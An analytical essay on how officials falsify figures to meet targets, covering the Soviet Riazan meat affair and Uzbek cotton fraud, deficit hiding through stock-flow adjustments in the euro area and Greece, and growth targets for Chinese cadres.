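Stalin assigned a few agencies outside the ordinary chain of command, including the control commission, to find out the truth. But the commission's investigators did not always punish people who lied. Managers constantly had to break rules to get anything done, and an investigator often could not tell whether someone had lied for private gain or "for the good of the cause". Experienced managers were also scarce. An official with compromising evidence about a subordinate could find it more useful to keep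 it in reserve, because it made the subordinate easier to control. Punishing a manager for missing an impossible plan risked drawing attention to whoever had set it.

Four out of five party cases ended with a transfer or something milder. The control commission or local party considered prosecution in only one case in seven, and Harrison found no relation between the penalty and the size of the fraud. The courts were much harsher in 1946–47. Of 249 people prosecuted in the first four months, they convicted 242, sent most of them to prison and sentenced four to death. For each additional defendant in a case, the average sentence was four or five months longer and the ringleader's was about a year longer. By the following summer the trials had almost stopped.

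A rational manager would have weighed the bonus against the usual penalty rather than the worst one. In most years the usual penalty was a small chance of a reprimand, and reprimands were a routine part of the job.

### The Riazan meat affair

In December 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per person by 1965. Meeting this target required raising meat deliveries from 8 million to more than 20 million tons a year. He chose Riazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow, to lead the way. Its party secretary, Aleksei Larionov, was an ally, and the region had apparently tripled its milk yields in five years. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013), a study based on party archives, found that local officials had been inflating the milk figures.

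Riazan delivered 48,400 tons of meat in 1958, and its official plan for 1959 was 51,000. On 30 December the regional party conference pledged 75,000, and Larionov telephoned Khrushchev with the news. Three days later a senior agricultural official arrived from Moscow and asked, supposedly on Khrushchev's behalf, for 150,000. Larionov agreed, the national newspaper *Pravda* put the pledge on its front page, and in February Khrushchev came to Riazan to praise it.

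Riazan completed the first 51,000 tons almost two months late. On 1 October it was 25,000 tons short of twice the plan, but 26,300 tons then appeared in ten days. Larionov had to find the third 51,000 tons. He gathered the district party secretaries and, in front of the others, first asked his closest allies whether they would deliver. They said yes, and nobody after them dared to refuse. One secretary recalled that Larionov never asked how they would do it. A "meat commission" then telephoned the districts at night to demand hundreds of tons by morning, and farms slaughtered animals they needed for the following year. On 16 December Riazan announced that it had reached 150,000 tons.

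Investigators later worked out where the meat had come from. Gorlizki compares their figures with those for Kirov, a similar region whose leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was competing with Larionov.

| Meat counted in 1959, in tons | Riazan | Kirov |
|---|---|---|
| The region's own deliveries | about 60,000 | about 56,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought up to fill the plan | 39,500 | about 37,000 |
| Cattle counted but left on the farms | 31,200 | 3,100 |
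| Receipts for meat that did not exist | 16,800 | under 1,000 |
| Reported total | 150,000 | about 97,000 |

(The Riazan items add up to slightly less than the total, and Kirov's own deliveries are what remains after subtracting the other items.)

Riazan's agents spent 237 million rubles on meat from neighbouring regions and even from Moscow shops. This was legal, but it did not increase the country's meat supply. The second method relied on an August 1959 rule that let farms have thin cattle weighed and counted, then keep them for fattening. Riazan used the rule for three times the original limit. Officials sometimes counted the same weight twice, and some of the cattle never existed. One of Larionov's deputies, V. P. Zenin, said that the head of the Russian republic's government had cleared the higher limit with Khrushchev.

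Issuing receipts for nonexistent meat was the most dangerous method. Shops and cooperatives sold meat back to the farms, which delivered it again as new, so farms, procurement offices, shops and accountants all had to take part. Five districts accounted for more than a third of the tonnage, and Larionov had known and promoted the party secretaries of all five for years.

Several people tried to expose the fraud. In the spring of 1959 inspectors from the agriculture ministry found deception on 11 state farms, but Larionov and two colleagues went to Moscow and the inquiry stopped. In October the statistical office of the Russian republic grew suspicious of the sudden 26,300 tons and sent two officials, but Larionov had them recalled. The following April a procurement instructor, Aleksei Evtiukhin, wrote to Khrushchev and to the control commission. He described how paperwork had circulated among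 shops, farms and the bank until the plan was complete, and asked, "What about the meat? Where is the meat?" His district secretary called a meeting at which 13 speakers denounced him as a drunkard, and gathered over 60 signatures against him. Evtiukhin backed down. When Moscow received a warning about another district, some 60 local officials signed a letter denying it, and a senior party official later said that so many signatures had made the denial hard to doubt.

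Larionov had pledged 200,000 tons for 1960. His farms owed almost 350 million rubles and had already slaughtered much of their livestock. By midsummer he could no longer contain the rumours. He killed himself on 22 September 1960, on the eve of his dismissal. The party expelled five leading officials in Riazan and prosecuted none, though investigations elsewhere led to the largest purge of regional party leaders since Stalin's death. In May 1961 the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting. Khrushchev's rivals used the affair against him when they removed him in 1964.

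The true figure of 60,000 tons was about 24% higher than the previous year's deliveries and well above the official plan. Larionov needed the fraud only because of the pledge. Khrushchev had publicly endorsed the pledge, so an honest report would have embarrassed him too.

Gorlizki attributes the difference between the two regions to trust. Larionov protected his district secretaries, who could expect him to cover for them if a false receipt came to light. He had relied on 18 of them in particular, and 15 of those in office in 1956 were still there in 1960. In Kirov, Pcheliakov bullied and dismissed his district secretaries, replacing 40 first secretaries in a region of 42 districts in 1954 and 1955 alone. Officials who might soon lose their jobs had little reason to commit a crime for him. People in Kirov also began investigating the false reports before Moscow took an interest.

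This argument is persuasive about the riskiest methods, since Kirov's leader was also under great pressure and pledged 180,000 tons in 1960. But two regions are too few to separate the effect of trust among local officials from the effect of protection in Moscow. Larionov had Khrushchev's personal backing, and his friends in Moscow stopped the inspections.

Harrison argues that the false reports may have done some good. If Larionov had cheated less and slaughtered more livestock, consumers would have suffered a worse shortage later. That is true of each false ton on its own, but the false reports also kept the campaign going and encouraged other regions to make similar promises, and they did not prevent the slaughter.

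### Uzbek cotton

In the 1970s Uzbekistan was the Soviet Union's main supplier of cotton. *The Crisis of Soviet Power in Central Asia* (Cucciolla, 2017) reports that planners demanded six million tons of raw cotton a year from the republic in the second half of the decade. The republic's leaders now had to reach that figure to stay in power.

The republic reached its cotton target partly by reporting cotton that did not exist. *Legitimation through Self‑Victimization* (Cucciolla, 2017) cites estimates that the state paid for 270,000 to 340,000 tons of nonexistent cotton every year, and that the fraud cost it almost four billion rubles between 1976 and 1983. The tonnage was about 5% of the target, which was enough to decide whether the republic met its plan. This is far below the average fraud in the party files, as one would expect if many farms added a little and a few added a lot.

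Moscow tolerated the practice under Leonid Brezhnev and began investigating it in 1983, after his death. By January 1985, 40 of the republic's 65 provincial party secretaries had lost their posts. The investigations officially involved more than 20,000 people. *The Last Purge* (Cucciolla, 2026) treats the affair as the last large anticorruption purge of the Soviet era.

The number of people involved is a poor guide to the number who falsified cotton figures. According to Cucciolla's thesis, only part of the corruption concerned cotton. Officials sent anonymous denunciations to settle internal disputes, and in 1989 a deputy prosecutor general accused the two best-known investigators of extorting confessions, including by torture. From that year, a commission in Uzbekistan reviewed the cases and contributed to the rehabilitation of almost 3,500 prisoners. But the republic's leaders had their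 own reasons to discredit the investigation, as they were building a national history in which Uzbekistan was Moscow's victim. Even if a defendant was innocent or had confessed under torture, that would not show that the missing cotton had existed.

The word *pripiska* and the practice it describes both remained in use after the Soviet Union collapsed. Kun.uz's *Cotton harvest is mixed with sand bags in Andijan* (2018) quotes an anonymous employee of a cotton collection point who had been finding bags of sand in the deliveries for more than a week. The head of the district had allegedly ordered this *pripiska* to avoid a reprimand from the head of the region. When staff complained, they were told to do their work quietly.

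### How far the figures were wrong

Western economists measuring Soviet growth had to decide how to treat false reports. In 1956 Alec Nove proposed what became known as the law of "equal cheating". He accepted that fraud exaggerated the level of output, but saw no reason for managers to cheat more in one year than in another, so the reported growth rate should be about right.

If managers exaggerate output by the same percentage every year, the growth rate is not distorted, even if the percentage is large, but a small change in the percentage can distort it a good deal. Suppose that true output rises from 100 to 105. If managers add 10% in both years, they report 110 and then 115.5, and reported growth is 5%, the same as true growth. If they add 10% in the first year and 12% in the second, they report 110 and then 117.6, and growth appears to be 6.9%.

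Gregory Grossman complained that economists had given Nove's law an "unmerited throne" because it was convenient. He and Stephen Shenfield suspected that more ambitious plans led to more false reports. If so, the statistics would be least reliable in the years when the government pushed hardest for growth.

Emigrants' accounts gave Nove some support, describing small lies as routine and large ones as rare. Berliner's informants said that managers often "prolonged" the month by borrowing output, but that inventing a figure outright was "a great crime and was rarely risked". A former ministry official told Shenfield and Philip Hanson that serious people did not falsify reports, because "everyone is checking up all the time". However, the Soviet Union let only fairly junior staff emigrate, and they often knew about large frauds only at second hand.

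The archives show that large frauds did occur and that senior officials took part in them. But the average fraud of 22 or 25% may not be typical, because small additions were less likely to attract a complaint and Moscow was less likely to pursue them. Harrison himself believes that most fraud was petty and went unrecorded. He estimates the amount of petty fraud partly from surveys in which scientists admitted to minor misconduct about 17 times as often as to fabricating data, and it is hard to know whether Soviet managers behaved in the same proportions.

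He also finds that the cases came in three waves, with peaks during the war, in 1952 and in 1960. Borrowing from the next month dominated the first wave and joint ventures the last. He argues that the waves came from changes in fraud rather than in policing. In these files, each additional case in a year went with an increase of more than 10% in the value of the frauds, whereas a crackdown should reduce the average size by bringing in many minor cases. The control commission also admitted in 1961 that it had neglected the warnings it received about farming.

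This counts against strictly equal cheating, and in his later account Harrison concludes that Shenfield was "on the right track". But the last peak is weaker evidence than it looks. Harrison dates each case by when the fraud happened, not when it was reported. After Riazan, investigators looked for similar schemes by regional leaders, and would have found many large frauds from 1960 even if there had been just as many in 1957. The files contain fewer than five cases a year on average, so a few decisions in Moscow about what to investigate could change the pattern.

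It is also unclear why fraud increased, if it did. Khrushchev's impossible meat targets fit Shenfield's explanation. In an earlier study, Harrison puts more weight on imitation. He found no obvious economic shock behind the waves of fraud, and suggests that managers copied each other as they saw false claims succeed. Impossible targets and imitation were both present in 1959, because regions that copied Riazan's methods had usually copied its promises first.

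Nove may still have been roughly right about growth over decades. A factory that counts next month's output early has to leave it out of next month's total, and officials were supposed to correct the plan figures when they discovered a large fraud. Published Soviet meat production was slightly lower in 1960 and 1961 than in 1959. But figures for single years are less reliable. The authorities were eager to put the Riazan affair behind them and never revised statistics after publishing them, so nobody can say how much of the nonexistent meat is still in the 1959 figure.

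## Deficit ceilings in the euro area

Countries that use the euro have agreed to limit their government deficits and debts. The annual deficit, the amount by which spending exceeds revenue, should be no more than 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Debt should be no more than 60% of GDP, or at least falling toward that level. Both limits apply to central, regional and local government and the social security funds combined.

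Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, explain why members of a currency union want deficit ceilings. Heavy public debt puts pressure on a central bank to allow inflation, which reduces the real value of the debt. In a currency union that inflation affects every member, so each government has more reason to borrow too much than it would with its own currency.

In the 1990s a country had to meet the limits before it could adopt the euro. The Stability and Growth Pact, which EU governments adopted in 1997, then required members to go on meeting them and allowed for fines. According to von Hagen and Wolff, breaching the deficit limit, unlike breaching the debt limit, also damaged a government's standing in European public debate. The deficit was therefore the figure governments most wanted to keep down.

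Statement's *Most EU Countries Breach Deficit and Debt Rules* (2026) reports that 11 of the 27 EU countries ran deficits above the limit of 3% of GDP in 2025, and that Germany's deficit was just under it at 2.7%.

### How governments report their deficits

Governments calculate their own deficits and debts and notify Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, every spring and autumn. Each notification covers the previous four years and includes a forecast for the current one. Eurostat checks the figures for past years and can publish them with a reservation if it doubts them. It does not check the forecasts, according to the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010). Yet forecasts also affect which countries the Commission examines. Its latest review (European Commission, 2026) covered countries whose actual deficit for 2025 or planned deficit for 2026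 was above 3%.

In 2010 the European Commission acknowledged that this system made no provision for deliberate misreporting. Eurostat had no power to audit. It could send inspectors to a country whose figures looked doubtful, but the rules confined them to "the purely statistical domain", so they could not examine, for example, whether a minister had pressured the statisticians. Eurostat also had almost no control over the bookkeeping of the ministries and hospitals that supplied the raw numbers. In 2005 the Commission had asked for something closer to audit powers, but the member states had agreed to only part of the request.

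A deficit has no buyer who could notice a false figure, as a Soviet steelworks' output did. Debt is usually harder to hide, because banks and bondholders keep their own records of what a government owes them. If a government's debt keeps growing faster than its reported deficits can explain, either the deficits leave something out or the government has borrowed for a purpose other than financing them.

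### The gap between deficit and debt

If a government borrows exactly enough to cover its deficit, its debt rises by the amount of the deficit. Economists call any difference between the two the stock-flow adjustment:

stock-flow adjustment = change in debt − deficit.

Suppose a country has a GDP of €100 billion. Its government collects €40 billion, spends €42.5 billion and borrows the difference. It also borrows €1 billion to pay to the state railway, which loses that much every year. The accountants can record this payment as a subsidy or as a purchase of new shares in the railway.

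| In billions of euros, or % of GDP | Subsidy | Purchase of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Increase in debt | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Stock-flow adjustment | 0 | 1.0 |

Suppose a government close to the deficit limit gives money to a loss-making state railway. The payment breaches the limit if it is recorded as spending but not if it is recorded as a purchase of shares, although the railway receives the same money and taxpayers owe the same amount. Buying shares does not add to the deficit because the government is supposed to receive something of equal value. EU accounting rules therefore allow this treatment only if the government expects a proper return, and a payment that covers regular losses counts as spending. Von Hagen and Wolff note that outsiders find it very hard to check which treatment is right. A finance ministry can nearly always argue that the railway is about to recover,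 so recording the payment as a share purchase is usually reclassification. It becomes falsification if the ministry knows that the shares are worthless.

Many stock-flow adjustments have legitimate causes. A government may cover a €90 deficit by selling a bond for €90 that makes no interest payments but repays €110 after four years. The rules count debt at face value, so its debt rises by €110 and the adjustment is €20. The €20 difference is recorded as interest over the four years. It adds €5 a year to the deficit but nothing to the debt, so the adjustment is −€5 each year, and the adjustments sum to zero by the time the bond matures.

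Adjustments of this kind should cancel out, but von Hagen and Wolff found that in most EU countries they did not. They added each country's deficits since 1980, or since the data began, to its debt at the start, and compared the total with its actual debt in 2003. Actual debt exceeded this total by 43% of GDP in Greece, 15% in Germany and 1% in the United Kingdom. The largest gap, 64%, was in Finland, which had spent budget surpluses on financial assets instead of repaying debt, so a large gap does not prove concealment.

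Single decisions explain part of the other gaps. In 1994 the Greek government officially recorded its debt to the Bank of Greece, and that year's adjustment was almost 19% of GDP. A year later the German government took over the debts of the Treuhandanstalt, the agency that had held East Germany's state firms. The German statistical office wanted to count them in the deficit as well as the debt. Finance minister Theo Waigel objected, and Eurostat accepted his view, which led to an adjustment of more than 6% of GDP. Von Hagen and Wolff describe the debt as previously hidden in the agency.

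### Cutting, breaching or hiding

To work out when a government would use such adjustments on purpose, von Hagen and Wolff used a model by the economist Gian Maria Milesi-Ferretti. A government wants its debt to rise by *W* this year, but the limit on its deficit is *L*. It chooses a reported deficit *D* and a hidden amount *S*, so its debt rises by *D* + *S*. It faces three costs:

- *a*(*W* − *D* − *S*)² for borrowing less than it wants, for instance by cutting popular spending
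- *b*₀ + *b*(*D* − *L*)² for openly breaching the limit
- *h*₀ + *hS*² for hiding, which stands for the damage to its reputation if people find out, weighted by the chance that they will.

If the fixed costs *b*₀ and *h*₀ are zero, the government does best to use all three options and equalise their marginal costs, so that *a*(*W* − *D* − *S*) = *b*(*D* − *L*) = *hS*. The smaller an option's coefficient (*a*, *b* or *h*), the more of the excess the government handles with it. For example, a government that wants to borrow 5% of GDP under a limit of 3% has an excess of 2% of GDP to divide among the three options.

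| Situation | Cut | Openly breached | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three options cost the same (*a* = *b* = *h* = 1) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A recession doubles the cost of cuts (*a* = 2) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Closer scrutiny makes hiding four times as costly (*h* = 4) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Any breach carries a fixed penalty (*b*₀ = 1) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the last case the government reports a deficit of exactly 3% while its debt rises by 4%, like the housing office that invents just enough homes to reach its quota. In the other three cases it reports a deficit above the limit but still hides part of the deficit, because a larger breach does it more harm.

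Von Hagen and Wolff expected that, once the Pact applied, large adjustments would go with small reported deficits, since a government that hides more has less to report. This pattern does not necessarily follow from the model, because a government that wants to borrow more will both report a larger deficit and hide more. Von Hagen and Wolff noted that a bad shock to the budget could have this effect, which would make the expected pattern harder to find.

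A test of the prediction covered the 15 countries that belonged to the EU before 2004. From 1980 to 1997 the correlation between adjustments and deficits was −0.03, which is practically no relationship. From 1998 to 2003 it was −0.53.

Countries like Finland could have produced much of this change without hiding anything. A government that uses a surplus to buy shares has a negative deficit and a positive adjustment. Von Hagen and Wolff therefore also ran regressions that controlled for the previous year's growth in debt. After 1997, an extra percentage point of GDP in the adjustment was associated with a deficit 0.25 points lower. When they left out Finland, Sweden and Luxembourg, which had all used surpluses to buy assets, the figure rose to 0.38, so those purchases do not explain the result.

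The effect was larger where the limit constrained governments. Among governments with deficits that were likely to increase their debt by more than 3% of GDP, an extra point of adjustment was associated with a deficit about 0.6 points lower, though the margin of error was wide. Other governments with deficits showed no clear effect. Adjustments also offset nearly all of the cyclical part of the deficit, as one would expect if cuts hurt most in a recession.

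The test for governments near the limit has a weakness because it sorts them by the growth of their debt, which is the sum of the deficit and the adjustment. Among countries with similar debt growth, a larger adjustment necessarily means a smaller deficit. Comparing the years before and after 1998 removes some of this problem, but the second period has only six years of data. The overall result is more reliable and is good evidence that the rule changed how governments kept their accounts, though it does not show which adjustments were deceptive.

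### A dispute over the residual

Later writers treated persistent adjustments as a warning of fiscal trouble. Alves, Mendes and Silva Leal (2026), in *Stock-Flow Adjustments and Fiscal Sustainability in the European Union*, argue that much of the evidence for this comes from a sign error. The adjustment is the change in debt plus the budget balance, which is the deficit with the sign reversed. The error is to subtract the balance, which adds the deficit instead of removing it.

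If a government has a deficit of 4 and its debt rises by 4, the true adjustment is zero. Mistakenly subtracting the budget balance (−4) instead of the deficit gives 4 − (−4) = 8, so every government with a large deficit appears to have a large adjustment too. Subtracting the primary balance, which leaves out interest payments, has a similar effect.

Alves and colleagues calculated the residual both ways for 27 EU countries from 1995 to 2024. Its correlation with the primary balance was −0.77 with the wrong sign and −0.13 with the right one. The mistake also made average adjustments in the countries on the euro area's periphery appear to be 14.5% of GDP a year between 2008 and 2015, when the correct formula gave −0.5%.

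This does not undermine the finding of von Hagen and Wolff, who subtracted the deficit from the change in debt, as the definition requires. The mistake would also have weakened their finding, because it makes large adjustments go with large deficits, whereas they found that large adjustments went with small ones. The two correlations are easy to confuse because both are negative, but the mistake produces a correlation with the balance, and von Hagen and Wolff found one with the deficit.

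The corrected figure of −0.13 could still count against them as newer evidence, since it means adjustments were, if anything, slightly larger when deficits were larger. But it covers 12 more countries and a much longer period, and it leaves interest out of the balance. Alves and colleagues also subtract last year's ratio of debt to GDP from this year's, so economic growth distorts the residual. Suppose a government owes €60 billion, balances its budget and borrows nothing, while GDP grows from €100 billion to €104 billion. Its debt ratio falls from 60% to 57.7%, and their formula gives an adjustment of −2.3% of GDP. Von Hagen and Wolff divided the change in debt in euros by GDP, which correctly gives zero.

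That problem may explain why the average adjustment in the new data is −2.4%, while von Hagen and Wolff found an average of +1.56% in earlier decades. It also pushes the correlation between the budget balance and the residual below zero, because booms improve the balance and lower this version of the residual. A fairer test would use changes in euros for the same 15 countries from 1998 to 2003.

The new results are more relevant to forecasting. Alves and colleagues found that the corrected adjustments barely predicted a country's primary balance over the following five years. This matters because, since the EU reformed its rules in 2024, the Commission has used long-range debt projections to set limits on spending, and it assumes that adjustments will be zero after the first two years in all but three countries. However, a government can hide part of this year's deficit without having weaker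 finances five years later, and Alves and colleagues accept that governments have used such operations to make their deficits look better.

### Transparency and elections

In the model, governments hide less when they are more likely to be caught. Alt, Lassen and Wehner tested this in *Moral Hazard in an Economic Union* (2012), using data on 14 EU countries from 1990 to 2007. They measured transparency mainly by how much budget information a government makes public. The Pact raised stock-flow adjustments by about 4% of GDP in the least transparent country and had no effect in the most transparent one. They concluded that opaque governments had mostly improved their reported deficits, while transparent ones had improved their actual finances.

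Elections and recessions had similar effects. In the least transparent countries, adjustments grew by about 1% of GDP for each year closer to an election, and by 1.6% for each percentage point that output fell below its trend. Neither increase appeared in the most transparent countries, and leaving out Greece did not change the main results.

Alt and colleagues gave each country a single transparency score for the whole period, so they could not observe whether a government that became more open also stopped hiding deficits. Transparent countries may have differed from the others in more important ways, such as having less debt or stronger courts. The pattern fits the model, but publishing more budget documents may not be enough to stop a government from hiding deficits.

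The link between the euro and larger adjustments continued after countries joined. Across 27 EU countries from 1998 to 2012, adjustments in euro members were larger by about 2.4% of government spending, allowing for growth, elections and some political differences. Among the 15 older EU members, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Euro governments also lent to Greece and other members during the debt crisis, which increased the lenders' debts without increasing their deficits.

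Researchers at the OECD took a more direct approach and listed individual accounting tricks. According to Alt and colleagues, the researchers found 206 in 15 countries between 1993 and 2003. About a quarter were in Greece, where the tricks lowered the deficit by an average of about 2% of GDP a year. The list includes legal one-off measures such as tax amnesties and omits undiscovered tricks.

### Greece joins the euro

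Official inspectors documented falsification in Greece in detail. The evidence comes from corrected accounts and from officials who had to explain them. Other researchers have looked for unusual patterns in the digits of reported figures, but Alt and colleagues do not rely on such tests because experts dispute whether they work.

To join the euro, Greece needed a deficit of no more than 3% of GDP in 1999. In May 2000 the official estimate was 1.6%. *The Greek data crises* (Andersen, 2020) reports that the figure eventually rose to 5.8% and concludes that Greece never met the condition. By the time the figure reached that level, Greece had been using the euro for several years.

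The truth began to emerge in 2004, when a newly elected Greek government ordered an audit and Eurostat demanded more information.

| Deficit for the year | Earlier figure, % of GDP | Revised figure, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 2001 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2002 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 2003 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 2007 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 2008 | 5.0 | 7.7 |

In every year but the last, the revision moved the deficit from below the limit to above it. (Up to October 2009, the figures for 2004 to 2006 also rose but stayed on the same side.)

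Weapons were the largest item in the 2004 revision, accounting for 1.9% of GDP in 2000 alone. The Greek government was supposed to record military equipment as spending when it arrived. The accounts included only a small part of the equipment, and information on deliveries was confidential, although the authorities had told Eurostat that they had full information. The authorities had also overestimated the surplus of the social security funds by €2.8 billion between 2001 and 2003, using an old survey and fragile assumptions. For 2003 they had counted on tax revenue worth 0.9% of GDP that did not materialise.

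Some of these look like the errors of a weak administration, but honest errors should sometimes overstate a deficit, and every substantial correction to the deficits of 2000 to 2003 raised them. This pattern suggests that the limit influenced the figures, although officials could have produced it without inventing anything, by rechecking only unwelcome numbers. The assurance about weapons deliveries is stronger evidence of deception, because it was a false statement about what the authorities themselves knew.

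Eurostat then gave Greece more attention than any other country. Between 2004 and early 2010 it made ten visits and published five reservations about Greek data. In 2008 its inspectors investigated a gap between the reported deficit for 2007 and the borrowing that had paid for it. The reported deficit rose from 2.8% to 3.5% of GDP as a result.

In April 2009 Eurostat accepted a deficit of 5.0% for 2008 from Greece without a reservation, after persuading the Greek authorities to raise it from 4.8%. The absence of a reservation is therefore weak evidence that a country has reported its figures honestly. Eurostat (2026) had no reservations about any member state's data in April 2026.

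### The three figures for 2008

On 2 October 2009 Greece reported to Eurostat a 2008 deficit of 5.6% of GDP. The opposition won a general election two days later, and on 21 October the authorities raised the figure to 7.7%. EU finance ministers asked for an explanation, which the European Commission published in January 2010.

Four bodies contributed to a Greek deficit notification. The General Accounting Office, part of the finance ministry, supplied the figures for central government. The National Statistical Service covered social security and local government, a payments authority reported grants from the EU, and the Bank of Greece compiled the financial accounts. Officials sometimes passed figures to each other by telephone, with no written record or signature. The finance ministry had to meet the deficit limit, but it also prepared the most important figures used to judge whether it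 had done so, and the statistical service was not independent of it.

The Commission's inspectors went through the revision item by item. The table groups the items by the inspectors' judgement of each.

| Judgement | Items | Effect on the 2008 deficit, € million | % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misreporting before 21 October | Interest, a cancelled swap, money from closed accounts | 960 | 0.40 |
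| Unwillingness to follow the rules | Debts that the state had guaranteed | 218 | 0.09 |
| Probable errors of method | Tax revenue, a loan to a privatisation agency | 880 | 0.37 |
| Still unclear or doubtful | A payment to a social security fund, social security and local balances, Treasury accounts | 1,502 | 0.63 |
| Wrong decision on 21 October | Hospital debts | 2,500 | 1.05 |
| Small or mixed items | EU grants, other hospital debts, the rest | 252 | 0.11 |
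| Total | | 6,312 | 2.64 |

The evidence of falsification is clearest in the interest figures. In March 2009 the accounting office's debt division had correctly calculated an expense of €495 million, but the office sent the statistical service a figure of €45 million. The office made two similar errors, which makes it less likely that a clerk dropped a digit. It left out a €210 million correction for a cancelled swap, a type of financial contract, although it had known the amount and the correct treatment since April. It also counted €300 million as revenue when the government had only moved its own money between accounts. All three errors lowered the reported deficit, and none remained after the election.

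The statistical service altered figures too. Its survey showed that public hospitals had about €3.3 billion in unpaid bills from 2005 to 2008, but the service recorded only about €2.3 billion. When Eurostat asked about hospital debts in April 2009, the Greek authorities sent health ministry documents certifying the lower amounts. On 2 October the service changed the figure for EU grants and told Eurostat it had new information. The payments authority later said its data had never changed.

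These cases were falsification rather than mistakes because somebody had the correct number and the government reported another. The amounts were modest. The three items from the accounting office came to 0.4% of GDP, and the missing hospital bills could add about as much if nearly all of them belonged to 2008. The reported deficit was already well above 3%, so these changes could not have brought Greece under the limit. They make more sense if, as in Milesi-Ferretti's model, a larger breach harms a government more than a smaller one.

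The largest single item was €2.5 billion of hospital debts, which had little to do with the falsified April figures. On 21 October the finance ministry told the statistical service to add this sum to the 2008 deficit, and the service objected. The addition brought the recorded total to €4.8 billion, well above the survey's €3.3 billion. Nobody knew how much the hospitals owed, and the ministry gave no reason for putting the whole sum in one year.

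A new government has a motive to assign old debts to a year when its opponents were in power, because they take the blame and its own record looks better. The hospital debts may well have been real, but moving them into 2008 without evidence was time-shifting, this time to make a deficit look larger. The new government also tried to count a loan it had decided to cancel in 2009 in the 2008 deficit. Eurostat objected to that reasoning but thought the correction might be right for another reason.

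The head of the statistical service contacted Eurostat repeatedly in the days before 21 October to complain of political interference. He said that the accounting office first gave him figures that implied a deficit of 6.7%, and that he was then told to wait until the office had met the minister, and finally to send the new notification regardless of his objections. His account shows that pressure on the statisticians continued after the election. It does not show which figure was right, and his own service had altered data earlier.

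Eurostat refused to validate the revised figure of 7.7%, so it cannot be taken as the true deficit. Less than a fifth of the increase came from items that the inspectors had called deliberate misreporting. The rest came from poor records, optimistic estimates, disputed accounting and a decision by the new ministers.

### The deficit for 2009

The best-known Greek figure is the deficit for 2009, which rose from 3.7% of GDP in the spring of that year to 12.5% in October and 15.4% in November 2010. The first two figures were forecasts, and the government reported the first when most of the year was still to come. Alves and colleagues describe the increase as a change in measurement rather than policy, which is therefore wrong for most of it.

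The European Commission said that the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions had caused the jump to 12.5%, but it did not say how much each contributed. In a recession, tax revenue falls and GDP shrinks, so the deficit grows as a share of GDP even when officials report it accurately. Some of the accounting problems that had distorted the 2008 figure probably also affected the forecast.

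A forecast can also be a lie if the forecasters do not believe it. Proving that the ministry lied in this way would require evidence of what it expected in the spring of 2009, but the Commission's inspectors examined only figures for past years. The rise from 12.5% to 15.4% is not purely a correction of the accounts, since the October forecast covered more than two months that had not yet happened.

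By November 2010 Greece had passed a law to make its statistical office independent, and the EU had given Eurostat stronger powers. The new Greek office, under Andreas Georgiou, put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP. Greek prosecutors later charged him with inflating the deficit.

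## Promotion targets for Chinese officials

A Chinese mayor answers to the Communist Party officials one level up, rather than to voters and other governments as a Greek finance minister did. These officials decide whether to promote the mayor, based partly on figures. Political scientists call this system cadre evaluation, where "cadre" means a party or government official.

China has five levels of government: the centre, 31 provinces, more than 300 prefectures, and below them counties and townships. A prefecture is usually a city with the countryside around it. Officials at the middle levels score the level below and report to the level above, so a provincial governor, like a Soviet regional secretary, benefits when the mayors' figures look good. Under party rules from 1998, assessors consider loyalty, ideological commitment and administrative ability as well as economic results. But according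 to *Growth at the Margin*, by the economist Kefan Chen (2025), figures play a decisive role, above all GDP growth.

The mayor also has power over the people who calculate the figures. Local statistical offices are formally branches of the National Bureau of Statistics in Beijing, but local governments set their budgets and decide which statisticians to promote (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*). Nian (2023) adds in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* that Beijing has few other ways to learn what is happening, because media exposure and protests bring it little information.

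Chinese officials had inflated figures with far worse results during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of the late 1950s to industrialise the country within a few years. Local officials won praise from their superiors by reporting grain harvests well above the real ones, and the state then took its usual share of the reported harvest. A county that harvests 100 tons, reports 200 and hands over a quarter of the reported amount loses half its grain. Collecting grain on the basis of inflated reports, together with the campaign's other policies, caused a famine that killed about thirty million people.

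### How targets rise from Beijing to the cities

After 1978 the Chinese government abandoned most of its central planning but kept its growth targets, which are now legally only guidelines. Each December the national leadership sets a target for the coming year, and provinces and cities then announce their own after months of meetings.

Economic growth targets tend to be higher at each lower level of government. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) found in *Target Setting in Tournaments* that provincial targets in the five-year plans since 1986 were generally 10 to 30% higher than the national one. From 2004 to 2015, cities' annual targets were two to three percentage points above those of their provinces. If the national target is 8%, a province might therefore aim for 10% and its cities for 12 or 13%. In 1993, the year after Deng Xiaoping toured southern China to promote market reforms, the central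 government raised its five-year target from 6% to 8.5%, and the provinces raised theirs from an average of 6.8% to 10.4%.

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the odds of promotion. The leaders of 31 provinces compete with each other, but city leaders compete only within their province, which typically has 10 or 11 cities. With fewer rivals, a city leader has a better chance of being promoted and will tolerate a harder target before giving up. Consistent with this theory, provinces with more cities set lower targets.

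Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) offer a simpler explanation in *Taming cycles*. Local officials set targets above the national one to make sure they meet it, and they are reluctant to lower them when growth slows. Targets therefore rise quickly in a boom and fall slowly afterwards. On either account, the lowest-level officials face the most demanding targets and also control the raw data.

### What an official gains

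Kefan Chen followed the careers of more than 1,600 city party secretaries over about two decades. Each extra percentage point of growth relative to the target raised the odds of promotion in a given year by about 9%, enough to turn a 10% chance into about 10.8%. Reaching the target seems to matter more. Officials who fell short had less than a 5% chance of promotion, while those who met or exceeded their targets had a chance of more than 10%, with a clear jump at the target itself.

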